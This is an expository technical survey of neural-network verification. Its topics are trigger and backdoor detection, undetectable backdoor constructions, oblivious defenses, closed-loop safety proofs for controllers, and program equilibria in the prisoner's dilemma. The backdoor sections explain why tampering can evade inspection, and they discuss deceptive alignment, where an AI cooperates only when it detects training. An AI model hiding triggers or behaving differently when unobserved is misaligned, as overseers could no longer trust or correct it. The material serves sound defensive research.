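A scanner could try the patterns one at a time and have a robustness verifier check whether each works on every input. Ten optional clauses give 1,024 patterns, which take about 17 hours to check at one minute each. With 40 clauses, the scan would take about two million years. A scanner could instead use earlier answers to choose its next query, but Wurm's result limits this too. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no scanner can always give the right answer using polynomially many queries and polynomial computation between them, even if the verifier answers each query instantly.

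Like other hardness results, this one is about the worst case. It also matters less when the buyer can state what the seller should do. If a verifier proves that the seller accepts every offer of 80 or more, whatever the optional clauses, then no trigger in those clauses can make it refuse such an offer, and the buyer doesn't need to search for one. Searching is more useful where nobody can specify the right decisions, as with photographs.

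The largest public test of trigger detection was TrojAI, which the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, began in 2020. Teams received trained networks and had to identify those with planted triggers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main strategies they found. One looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when there are reference networks for comparison, but it does much worse on large ones. The other, trigger inversion, works backward from the network to find a pattern that would activate the planted behavior. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program.

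Trigger inversion often treats the pattern as continuous so that it can improve the pattern gradually. But a clause is either in a contract (1) or not (0), and a continuous search can set it to 1/2, which no real contract has. Wurm gives a clean network that appears to have a trigger only because of such values, and suggests that this may explain why scanners sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

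Even a real pattern doesn't prove bad intent. TrojAI's teams found that networks often develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker may be able to exploit these like planted ones. Some patterns are harmless. A seller network that rejects every contract with an unlimited-liability clause meets Wurm's definition of a network with a trigger, but that rule is probably a reasonable precaution.

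The definition also misses triggers that aren't fixed patterns, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation in a language model. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models.

### When the weights change

The seller may not run exactly the weights that the buyer inspected. Companies often compress networks by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantization) or by removing some weights (pruning). If the buyer also receives the compressed weights, it can compare the two networks, but they usually aren't exactly equivalent because compression changes some outputs slightly. Teuber and colleagues propose requiring only that the compressed network make the same decision wherever the original is sufficiently confident. This can give guarantees over large parts of the input space instead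 of small boxes around chosen inputs.

The buyer may also be able to reuse work from the original network's proof. *MUC-G4* (2025) takes the reasons cases were ruled out in that proof and checks whether they still hold for the compressed network. They often do after quantization, which mostly leaves the same units active. Pruning changes the active units more, and the remaining search then takes more computation.

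The buyer may know the weights only approximately, because radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in memory, and analog chips store every weight with a small error. The buyer then needs to know whether any combination of input and weights within the tolerance produces an unsafe output.

This question has only "there is" quantifiers, but it is probably harder than NP. When the weights are known, each unit multiplies unknown values by fixed numbers, so the conditions are linear once we know which units are active. If the weights are unknown too, the network multiplies unknowns by each other. For example, if a signal of 1 passes through two connections that share a weight $w$ between 1 and 2, the output is $w^2$. This equals 2 only when $w = \sqrt{2}$, which can't be written exactly as a fraction. The earlier argument that every violation has a short certificate relied on linear conditions,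 so it fails here.

Wurm proves that the problem is complete for the class $\exists\mathbb{R}$, which contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. This holds even for networks without activation functions, whose ordinary verification takes only polynomial time. The problem stays just as hard when the tolerances shrink as the network grows. The proof requires some stored weights to appear in two places, as they do in many image networks. Wurm leaves open the cases where each weight appears only once or only one weight is uncertain.

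When the weights are unknown, the mixed-integer encodings that verifiers use no longer apply, and no other mixed-integer encoding of polynomial size exists unless $\exists\mathbb{R}$ equals NP. Soltanalian's random noise doesn't cause this difficulty, because the verifier sees the weights after the noise is applied.

Sound bounds can still settle easy cases. The two-unit agent described earlier defects if its score reaches 1.25, and its highest score is 1. Suppose every weight and constant may be off by 1 percent. The worst case is at input (1, 1), where the two units output at most 0.02 and 1.03. The output weights are at most 1.01, so the score is at most 1.0605, which is below 1.25, and the agent still never defects.

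### Tampering that inspection cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are tampered networks that no efficient test can tell apart from honestly trained ones, even if the test reads every weight.

Every input to such a tampered network can be changed slightly to get a different decision, so a sound verifier never proves the network robust. If the verifier is efficient, it must also almost always fail to prove honest networks of the same kind robust. Otherwise its verdicts could be used to distinguish them from tampered ones, which no efficient test can do. A buyer who insists on a proof is still safe but will have to turn away honest sellers who trained their networks in this way.

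The result covers only two training methods for networks with one hidden layer, and the dishonest trainer has to control the random numbers used in training. It doesn't show that someone can tamper undetectably with any given network, such as a language model.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. Most networks in use have a trained first layer, so they don't qualify. The dishonest trainer also gains a different ability, which is to find distinct inputs with almost identical outputs. Bogdanov and colleagues add that one of the 2022 constructions gives the trainer no special advantage,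 because someone without the secret can find harmful inputs at least as effectively. The tampering in that construction is still undetectable.

Because these methods depend on controlling the randomness, the buyer could ask to supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the seller ran the agreed training program correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss this defense but note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The defense also requires a standard training program, so it doesn't suit a seller whose main contribution is knowing how to train the network.

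### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender may be able to disable a trigger without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to detect them first.

Suppose the buyer has a network that estimates shipping costs, and the true cost is 5 dollars plus 2 dollars per kilogram. The network is right nearly everywhere, but its maker has made it return 500 dollars for a parcel of 83 kilograms. To find the cost of that parcel, the buyer queries the network at two random parcel weights instead, say 20 and 50 kilograms, and gets 45 and 105 dollars. The line through these two points gives the correct cost at 83 kilograms, 171 dollars. The buyer repeats this with other random pairs and takes the median of the results, so a few wrong answers don't matter. The maker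 can't prevent this by choosing a different trigger, because the buyer queries random points, where the network is usually right.

When the network has many input variables, the defender chooses two random points on a line through the input of interest, so that each point alone is uniformly distributed over the region. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of variables, and the defender needs no new training data. However, small errors in the network's answers grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables, and in the basic version an attacker can still control where the final answer falls within that margin of error.

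The method can be used on an untrusted network. It checks the network's average accuracy with a few labeled examples, but it works only if the true answers are close to a linear function. Other versions handle polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs. No such method can work for every task. If the true answers have no structure, correct answers at other points don't help find the answer at a given point, and cleaning the network takes no less work than training a new one.

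This suits an estimate of shipping costs better than a negotiation, because a shipment has a true cost but there is no correct answer to whether the seller should accept 83. The buyer also doesn't run the seller's network, so the seller would have to agree to have its decisions filtered.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a defender has to judge only one input at a time. An attacker starts with a function and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. The attacker then changes the function's answer on the trigger and on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender gets either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

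One defense labels random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and compares the two functions' answers on the input being checked. A small sample will usually miss the inputs that the trigger changes, so the new function tends to give the original answer. The defender repeats this and takes a majority vote. With unlimited computing power, reliable defense is possible exactly when $\varepsilon$, the fraction of inputs the trigger affects, is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension* of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label yes or no in every combination. For functions that compare a weighted sum of 100 numbers with a threshold, it is 101, so the trigger must affect far fewer than one input in 101.

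Some defenses take much less computation. A decision tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no questions to a final leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a leaf 30 or more questions deep. If the attacker changes very few inputs, the trigger usually ends up at such a leaf, so the defender can reject any input that takes an unusually long path. But Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defense works for polynomial-size circuits in general. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so no efficient defense works for all neural networks either.

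The positive results depend on the trigger being random. A dishonest seller would choose its own trigger, and the defender may then be unable to tell which function is the original.

Christiano and colleagues point out a similar weakness in their own motivation. They study triggers as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs that it is in training and stops when those signs are missing. In that case, training produces the bad behavior and nobody chooses a random trigger, so a defense that trains another network might reproduce the behavior. They see more promise in defenses based on how a network computes its answer, such as the decision-tree defense, but few examples exist so far. The developer of such a system could at least examine the whole training process, which might reveal a trigger that can't be found from the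 weights alone.

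## Behavior over many steps

A network that negotiates sales can pass every check described so far and still fail over a whole negotiation, because each of its actions changes what it observes next. Suppose a verifier proves that the network never lowers its asking price by more than 2 dollars in one round. If the price starts at 100 dollars and the network's owner can't afford to go below 60, this limit protects the owner for only 20 rounds. In round 21 the price can drop to 58 dollars, even though the network never lowered it by more than 2 dollars at a time.

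### Safe decisions and unsafe runs

To rule this out, a verifier has to examine the closed loop, in which the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the policy responds to that state. The state includes everything that affects what can happen next. In a negotiation, it might be the price, the round, the stock and whatever the seller remembers.

Katz and colleagues had proved rules about single decisions by 45 collision avoidance networks. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the same networks in a closed loop. They favored the system by assuming perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from the collision states, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet horizontally and have no vertical separation. They then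 worked backward one second at a time, computing which earlier states could have led to each state given the networks' advice, until they reached one in which the intruder was still out of range.

To make this manageable, they rounded the states to a grid, which sorted the possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the collision still happened when they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding. In one case, the drone was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system's advice turned it back. In another, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

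Random simulation missed the more surprising failures. About 17 in every 1.5 million simulated encounters in level flight ended in a collision. In 150 million such encounters, the drone never flew faster than 453 feet per second in a collision, while the backward search found a collision with the drone flying at 881.6 feet per second.

### Always, eventually and until

*Reachability* is the question of whether a closed loop can get from some starting state to some target state, such as a collision. It is bounded if the number of steps is limited and unbounded otherwise.

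Many promises about runs need more than a single target. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such promises, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe its main operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Next | True at the next step | The seller answers in the next round |
| Always | True now and at every later step | The asking price is at least 60 |
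| Eventually | True now or at some later step | The seller accepts or walks away |
| Until | One condition stays true until another becomes true, which must happen | The seller reserves the goods until the buyer replies |

The operators can be combined. Manganaris and colleagues give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while the room is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

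If an "always" promise is false, a finite run ending at the first violation proves it. A false "eventually" promise is harder to refute, because a seller that has haggled for 500 rounds without accepting or walking away might still do so in round 501. But if the closed loop can return to exactly the same state during the haggling, it can repeat the same rounds forever. Such a run, called a *lasso* because it leads into a loop, is a finite counterexample to "eventually".

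With a step limit, both kinds of property reduce to a finite list of conditions. If the environment is also piecewise linear, a verifier can chain together a copy of the policy and the environment for each step and treat the result as a single deep ReLU network.

### A two-piece map

Even a very simple closed loop can be hard to predict. Let $x$ be an asking price rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and suppose the policy and environment together turn it into

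$$T(x) = 2x - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12)$$

in the next round. Up to 1/2, the ReLU unit is inactive and $T$ doubles $x$. Above 1/2 the formula becomes $2 - 2x$, which folds the upper half of the range back down toward 0.

Suppose we know the starting value to within 0.001:

| Step | Possible values | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 0.101 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.8 to 0.808 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.4 to 0.464 | 0.064 |
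| 9 | 0.288 to 0.8 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.4 to 1 | 0.6 |
| 11 | 0 to 1 | 1 |

The uncertainty doubles at every step until the range contains 1/2, where the fold makes parts of the range overlap. After 11 steps, the starting information no longer helps predict $x$. The claim that $x$ stays below 0.95 is true for the first nine steps but false for some starting values at the tenth, so a proof covering only nine steps would not reveal the failure.

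Applying $T$ for $k$ steps gives a function with $2^k$ linear pieces, each with slope $2^k$ or $-2^k$. Twenty copies of $T$ in a row contain only 20 unstable units, but each of the 1,048,576 combinations of active and inactive units occurs for some starting value.

Fast bounds also become looser over many steps, because the error from each step feeds into the next. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, simple interval bounds place $T(x)$ between −2 and 2. The bounds widen to −10 and 4 after a second step and to −34 and 8 after a third, although the true value always stays between 0 and 1.

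### How hard the question gets as the time limit grows

*Iterated Narrow Networks* settles how hard reachability is for a ReLU network four units wide that repeatedly receives its own output as input. The answer depends on the step limit and how it is written:

| Step limit | Deciding whether some start reaches the target |
|---|---|
| Written in unary | NP-complete |
| Written in binary | NEXP-complete |
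| None | Undecidable |

A limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks to write in unary, so the question gets longer as the limit grows. In binary the same limit takes ten digits, and a limit with 100 digits can allow about $10^{30}$ steps. *NEXP* is the counterpart of NP in which certificates may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. NEXP is provably larger than NP, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time even if P = NP.

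*Undecidable* means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every network, however long it runs. The problem is undecidable even if the verifier knows the exact starting state. The verifier can run the network and will find out if the target is reached, but if that hasn't happened after a trillion steps, there is no general way to know whether it ever will. The paper shows that a rough answer is no easier to get, since estimating the network's lowest output over all permitted steps to within an error of less than 1/4 has the same three levels of difficulty.

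These results hold because the repeated network can run any computer program. The proof uses a *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer. It has a tape of cells that each hold 0 or 1, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The machine's current state and the symbol under the head determine which rule applies, and that rule specifies what to write, which way to move the head, and which state comes next.

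The network stores the tape on each side of the head as a number written in base 4, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. Suppose the cells from the head onward contain 0, 1, 1, and the cell to the left contains 0. Ignoring the rest of the tape, the right-hand number is 0.133 in base 4, or 31/64, and the left-hand number is 0.1, or 1/4. To read the symbol under the head, the network computes

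$$\mathrm{lead}(x) = 1 + 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac34),$$

which is 1 if the first digit is 1 and 3 if it is 3. Here it is 1, so the head reads the symbol 0. If the rule is "write 1 and move right", the network removes the first digit from the right-hand number by computing $4x - \mathrm{lead}(x)$, which gives 15/16, or 0.33 in base 4. It then puts the digit 3 at the front of the left-hand number by computing $(3 + 1/4)/4 = 13/16$, or 0.31. In the full construction, the first few digits of the right-hand number also hold the machine's state. Each machine step takes a fixed number of passes through the network, and the tape can be as long as the program needs because a real number has infinitely many digits.

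Most starting values don't encode a tape. For example, 1/8 is 0.02 in base 4, which isn't a valid encoding. The network uses one of its four numbers as a flag, which becomes positive when the head reads an invalid digit and never decreases. The flag must be zero in the target region, so invalid starting values can't reach it by accident.

### What Rice's theorem covers

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, extends this kind of impossibility to programs in general. If some programs have a given property of input-output behavior and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property.

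For example, no algorithm can decide for every seller whether it ever quotes a price below 60. Given any program $P$, we could write a seller that first runs $P$ and then quotes 1 dollar. This seller quotes a price below 60 exactly when $P$ stops, so an algorithm that could decide the question for every seller could also decide whether any program stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

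The theorem doesn't apply to one pass of a fixed feedforward network. The network's architecture fixes the number of operations in a pass, so nobody can embed an arbitrary program $P$ in it. A complete verifier always finishes with the right answer, though it may need millions of years for a large network.

Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs. If the last line of the seller's code raises every quote below 60 to 60, the seller keeps its promise whatever $P$ does. The buyer can still refuse any seller it can't verify.

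### What finite precision changes

Real computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, which removes the undecidability but can also change the behavior. If $x$ starts at 0.4, it never reaches 0 in exact arithmetic, because the map $T$ takes 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.8 back to 0.4. It does reach 0 on a computer using standard double precision, which rounds 0.4 to a fraction whose denominator is $2^{53}$. Each application of $T$ halves the denominator, and after 54 steps the value is 0, where it stays.

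The Turing machine construction also breaks down, because each time the network removes a digit, it multiplies the number and any error in it by 4. A double-precision number runs out of digits after about 26 such steps. *Iterated Narrow Networks* notes that its proof depends on this stretching, and conjectures that networks that never increase the distance between two states avoid the two harder levels.

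A deterministic closed loop with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state, and from then on it cycles through the same states. Its long-run behavior is therefore decidable in principle by running the loop until a state repeats. If the state consists of four double-precision numbers, however, this could take up to $2^{256}$ steps, or about $10^{77}$, which makes the general method impractical.

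Much coarser rounding makes this kind of enumeration practical. Bak and Tran point out that rounding a controller's inputs to a grid makes it behave like a large lookup table, whatever the size of its network. With the drone's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that the rounded system never has a collision, under the same assumptions as before. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. It doesn't cover the original networks, so an operator would have to install the rounding step as well to get the guarantee.

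### Proving "always" with a one-step check

Unbounded promises about particular closed loops often have short proofs. Suppose the seller halves its concession every round. If $a$ is the asking price and $c$ the next concession, then

$$a' = a - c, \qquad c' = c/2,$$

where the primes mark the values in the next round. Starting from $a = 100$ and $c = 20$, the price goes to 80, 70, 65, 62.5 and so on. We want to prove that it never falls below 60.

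An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains every starting state and that the closed loop can't leave in one step. If the set contains no bad states, the loop is safe forever. The obvious candidate here, the set of all states with $a \ge 60$, fails because it includes the state $a = 60$, $c = 20$, which the seller never reaches but which leads to a price of 40.

The candidate has to take future concessions into account. They add up to $c + c/2 + c/4 + \dots = 2c$, so we can try the set of states with $a - 2c \ge 60$ and $c \ge 0$. The starting state qualifies, since 100 − 40 = 60. After one round,

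$$a' - 2c' = (a - c) - c = a - 2c,$$

so the first condition stays true, and half of a nonnegative concession is still nonnegative. Every state in the set has a price of at least 60, so the promise holds for any number of rounds.

A *barrier function* expresses the same idea as a single number. It is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every bad state, and no step can raise it from zero or below to above zero. In the example, $B = 60 - a + 2c$ works for states with $c \ge 0$. A *Lyapunov function* proves that a system settles toward a desired state. It is zero at that state, positive elsewhere, and shrinks at every step. The concession $c$ can itself serve as one. It halves each round, so it falls below one cent after 11 rounds and keeps approaching zero.

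Checking any of these certificates requires a proof about only one step over a region of states. An ordinary verifier can attempt that proof if the environment's rules are simple enough. Finding a certificate is usually harder than checking it. Undecidability implies that some safe systems have no certificate of any fixed, checkable kind. If every safe system had one, a program could decide safety by running the system while testing every possible certificate in turn, until it found either a violation or a valid certificate.

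For complicated systems, researchers often train a second neural network to serve as the barrier or Lyapunov function. Marzari and colleagues observe that this shifts the work of verification to the second network. Operators can also use a barrier function while the policy is running to block or change any action that would cross the barrier.

### Agents with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) presents a verifier for agents whose networks carry a memory from one step to the next. The verifier treats the memory as part of the state and can check properties that use "always", "eventually" and "until", with or without a time limit. The paper proves that the problem is decidable with a time limit and undecidable without one, so the verifier sometimes has to return "unknown" for properties without a time limit.

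The verifier first carries bounds forward through the policy, its memory and the environment. Hosseini and colleagues give a small example in which the bounds on a memory value grow from 1 to 2 to 3 over three steps, although the actual value is always 0. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier writes all the steps as one exact mixed-integer program. The verifier uses the bounds to identify stable units, which makes the program easier to solve.

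To prove that a property always holds, with no limit on the number of steps, the method searches for an invariant, which is a set of states that the system never leaves. It can start with the initial states and add every state they lead to until nothing new appears, or start with all possible states and follow them forward until only safe ones remain. To refute a claim that something eventually happens, again with no step limit, it looks for a lasso, which is a path that enters a loop without the event ever happening.

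Hosseini and colleagues trained small policies for simulated control tasks and gave each query up to 10,000 seconds. On Cart Pole, where the policy pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, they proved that a policy with two memory layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced forever. Each proof took 5 to 12 seconds across the four angle limits they tried. A policy with one layer of 16 units failed all four. Two of the four queries ran out of time for a policy with one layer of 32 units.

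They then asked whether a policy always eventually swings a pendulum upright, searching up to 20 steps ahead. Bounds alone settled none of these queries, and three of the four queries about a policy with two layers of 10 units timed out.

Verification time also grows quickly with the number of steps. For a lunar lander with two memory layers of 32 units, the verifier bounded the craft's angle after one or two steps in about a tenth of a second. Ten steps took between 396 and 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 for the previous best method. In a task where two or four agents must spread out over a set of landmarks, the time grew almost exponentially over nine steps.

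These proofs apply to simplified environments, in which Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in the real equations of motion with piecewise linear approximations. Despite the proof for Cart Pole, the pole could still fall in the original simulator if the approximation error is large enough.

### Neural controllers in 2026

The ARCH competition gives a broader picture of what current tools can prove about closed loops. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools did on 12 benchmarks, most of them with realistic nonlinear physics. Holzinger and Ladner (2026), in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*, judged the results of all four tools repeatable. A selection:

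| Task | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance behind a braking car | 50 | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds |
| Steer a robot around an obstacle, ordinary training | 30 | Two tools proved it, in 135 and 412 seconds |
| The same task, training for robustness | 30 | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 seconds |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height and hold it there | 50 | Two tools proved it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
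| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | One tool proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| Approach another spacecraft within a speed limit | 40 | No tool proved it |

The networks are small, with at most a thousand units, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. Verifiers of single decisions can handle far larger ones, such as the image classifier VGG-16, which has 138 million weights. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the repeated interaction between network and environment may cause much of the difficulty, since each control step can loosen the bounds further. The pole benchmark runs for ten seconds with a control step every 0.02 seconds. The tool that solved it did so after shrinking the range of each of the four starting values to 40 percent of its original width, which left less than 3 percent of the original region. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the spacecraft benchmark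 to its nonlinear speed limit, and one tool completed a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

On the robot task, the training method greatly affected verification time. Both controllers have two hidden layers of 64 units, but one tool needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds for the robust one. A seller who wants buyers to be able to verify a controller's long-run behavior could probably benefit from similar robust training.

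The organizers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the set of solved problems hardly changed. The clearest progress was in speed. One tool cut the time for a proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Each benchmark covers a limited period, at most 40 seconds (for the spacecraft), so none of the results shows that a controller is safe indefinitely.

### When the model of the environment is wrong

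A proof about a closed loop depends on the environment's rules as much as on the weights. Suppose the seller that halves its concessions also has to lower its price by 10 cents a round because of a storage cost missing from the model. The invariant then fails, and the price drops below 60 in the seventh round. The proof was correct for the model, and the buyer would have found nothing wrong with the weights.

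Two ARCH benchmarks show how much such details can matter. In one, an aircraft descends toward another just below it, and networks advise the pilot to climb or descend. The pilot may follow the same advice with slightly different accelerations. For an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, two tools proved the aircraft safe if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a near collision if the pilot always picks the worst. In the other benchmark, a controller has to bring a pendulum close to upright within half a second. Three tools proved that it does so if it updates its output every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modeled continuous updates, under which the same network misses the deadline.

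One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the model, for example by requiring the one-step check to succeed for every storage cost between 0 and 10 cents, or for every acceleration the pilot might choose. This gives a stronger guarantee, but a policy that passed the original check may fail the new one. The halving seller fails it, so its owner would have to change the policy, perhaps by having it stop making concessions near 60. Marzari and colleagues list uncertainty about the environment among the field's open problems, since real environments also change over time.

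In a negotiation, the environment includes the buyer. The halving seller ignores the buyer's offers, so its certificate holds for any buyer. If its concessions depended on those offers, the one-step check would have to cover every offer the buyer could make, including offers from a buyer who had studied the weights and was trying to push the price below 60.

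## Strategic properties in games with fixed rules

In a game with fixed rules, a guarantee that holds against every possible opponent has an exact meaning, and some such guarantees are easy to check.

### Three claims about a repeated game

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose one player is a neural network and the payoffs are as follows, with the network's payoff first:

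| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
|---|---|---|
| Network cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Network defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose a network plays 100 rounds against an opponent. The network is deterministic and reads only the last $m$ rounds, with any rounds before the start counted as mutual cooperation. Each round has four possible outcomes, so the network can receive only $4^m$ different inputs, which is 64 for $m = 3$ and about 1.1 trillion for $m = 20$. At a million runs per second, an opponent with the weights could record the network's move for every input instantly for $m = 3$ and in about 13 days for $m = 20$.

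For example, the table for $m = 3$ might show that the network defects if the counterpart defected in at least two of the last three rounds, and cooperates otherwise.

A single run is enough to check the claim that the network never defects first. Until somebody defects, the network receives the same input every round, three rounds of mutual cooperation. It cooperates on that input, so the claim is true. One run would also be enough for $m = 20$.

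Whether the network retaliates depends on the definition of retaliation. If it means defecting in the round after every defection by the counterpart, the claim covers the 32 inputs in which the counterpart defected in the most recent round, and it is false because the network forgives an isolated defection. If it means defecting after the counterpart has defected twice within three rounds, the claim is true.

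The claim that the network secures a minimum payoff against every opponent takes more work, since an opponent can play $2^{100}$ different sequences of moves. But we can calculate backward from the last round. Let $V_r(h)$ be the lowest total the network can get from the final $r$ rounds if the recent history is $h$. Then $V_0(h) = 0$ and

$$V_r(h) = \min_{b \in \{C, D\}} \big[\, u(\pi(h), b) + V_{r-1}(h') \,\big],$$

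where $\pi(h)$ is the network's move, $b$ the opponent's move, $u$ the network's payoff and $h'$ the history after the round. With 64 histories, 100 rounds and two moves, this takes 12,800 small steps. The answer is 98 points. The worst opponent defects every round, which earns the network 0 twice and then 1 in each of the other 98 rounds. No policy can guarantee more than 100, because the opponent can always defect.

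A similar calculation finds the *best response* to a fixed policy, which is the strategy that maximizes the opponent's payoff. In a long game, the best response to this network is to cooperate twice, defect once and repeat. The network never retaliates against this pattern, so the opponent averages about 3.67 points a round and the network averages 2. Mutual cooperation would give each player 3.

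All three claims quantify only over the opponent's moves. The network receives no other information about the opponent, so it responds the same way to any two opponents who make the same moves, whatever their motives. An opponent who randomizes only mixes sequences of moves that the check already covers. The claims therefore resemble the closed-loop properties with a step limit in the previous section, with the opponent taking the place of an unpredictable environment. The framework of Hosseini and colleagues already lets the environment move to any state in a set, and it can represent an opponent's choices in the same way. The claims stay decidable even with unlimited rounds, because only $4^m$ inputs exist. For $m = 30$, however, tabulating them would take over 36,000 years, so a verifier would have to bound the network's outputs over many inputs at once, as it does for images.

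### A claim about other policies

A fourth, similar-sounding claim is that the network cooperates with any counterpart that would cooperate with it. If this only means a counterpart that cooperates in every round, the single run above is enough to check it. But a counterpart might instead defect twice and then copy the network's previous move. The network cooperates with it in the first two rounds and defects in the third. The counterpart cooperates in the third round and copies that defection in the fourth, and from then on both defect. If the network had kept cooperating, the counterpart would have cooperated from the third round on.

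The record of moves doesn't show what the counterpart would have done. To satisfy the stronger claim, the network would need access to the counterpart's policy, and the counterpart may want access to the network's. If each cooperates exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent. If one of them instead cooperates exactly when the other defects, no outcome is consistent.

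If each program runs the other to see what it does, the first has to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither ever finishes.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each owner submits a program, the programs receive each other's source code, and they then play a single round. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither owner could earn more by submitting a different program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of CliqueBot earn 3 each, while an owner who switches to any other program faces defection and earns at most 1.

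This equilibrium is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. Neural networks would have the same problem, because reordering the units in a layer changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes.

Barasz and colleagues' FairBot bases its choice on the other program's behavior. It searches for a proof, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the other program cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. If the formal system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

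FairBot's behavior against a copy of itself is less obvious. Let $A$ be the statement that the two copies cooperate, and write $\Box A$ for "$A$ has a proof". The code implies $\Box A \to A$, because if a proof exists, both copies find it and cooperate. By *Löb's theorem* (1955), whenever the system proves $\Box A \to A$, it also proves $A$, so the two copies cooperate.

The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $A$".

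1. Suppose $L$ has a proof. The system can then also prove that $L$ has a proof, and combining the two gives a proof of $A$.
2. The system can formalize step 1, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box A$.
3. Together with $\Box A \to A$, this gives $\Box L \to A$, which is equivalent to $L$. So the system has proved $L$.
4. By step 1, it can also prove $A$.

So both copies find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots also cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and in some cases when they use different formal systems.

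FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, so a real program needs a limit. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a version called DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation") that considers only proofs of at most $k$ symbols. DupocBot still cooperates with itself if $k$ is large enough.

However, DupocBot does not satisfy the fourth claim, because it defects against CupodBot, which cooperates with it. CupodBot, DupocBot's mirror image, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program defects. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when the two meet. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never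 cooperates with a defector, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates for every $k$.

One open case is whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot, a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot itself. CupodTrollBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate back, DupocBot would need a proof of at most $k$ symbols that CupodTrollBot's search for a proof of at most $k$ symbols fails. Whether one exists depends on an unsolved problem about how long a formal system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be.

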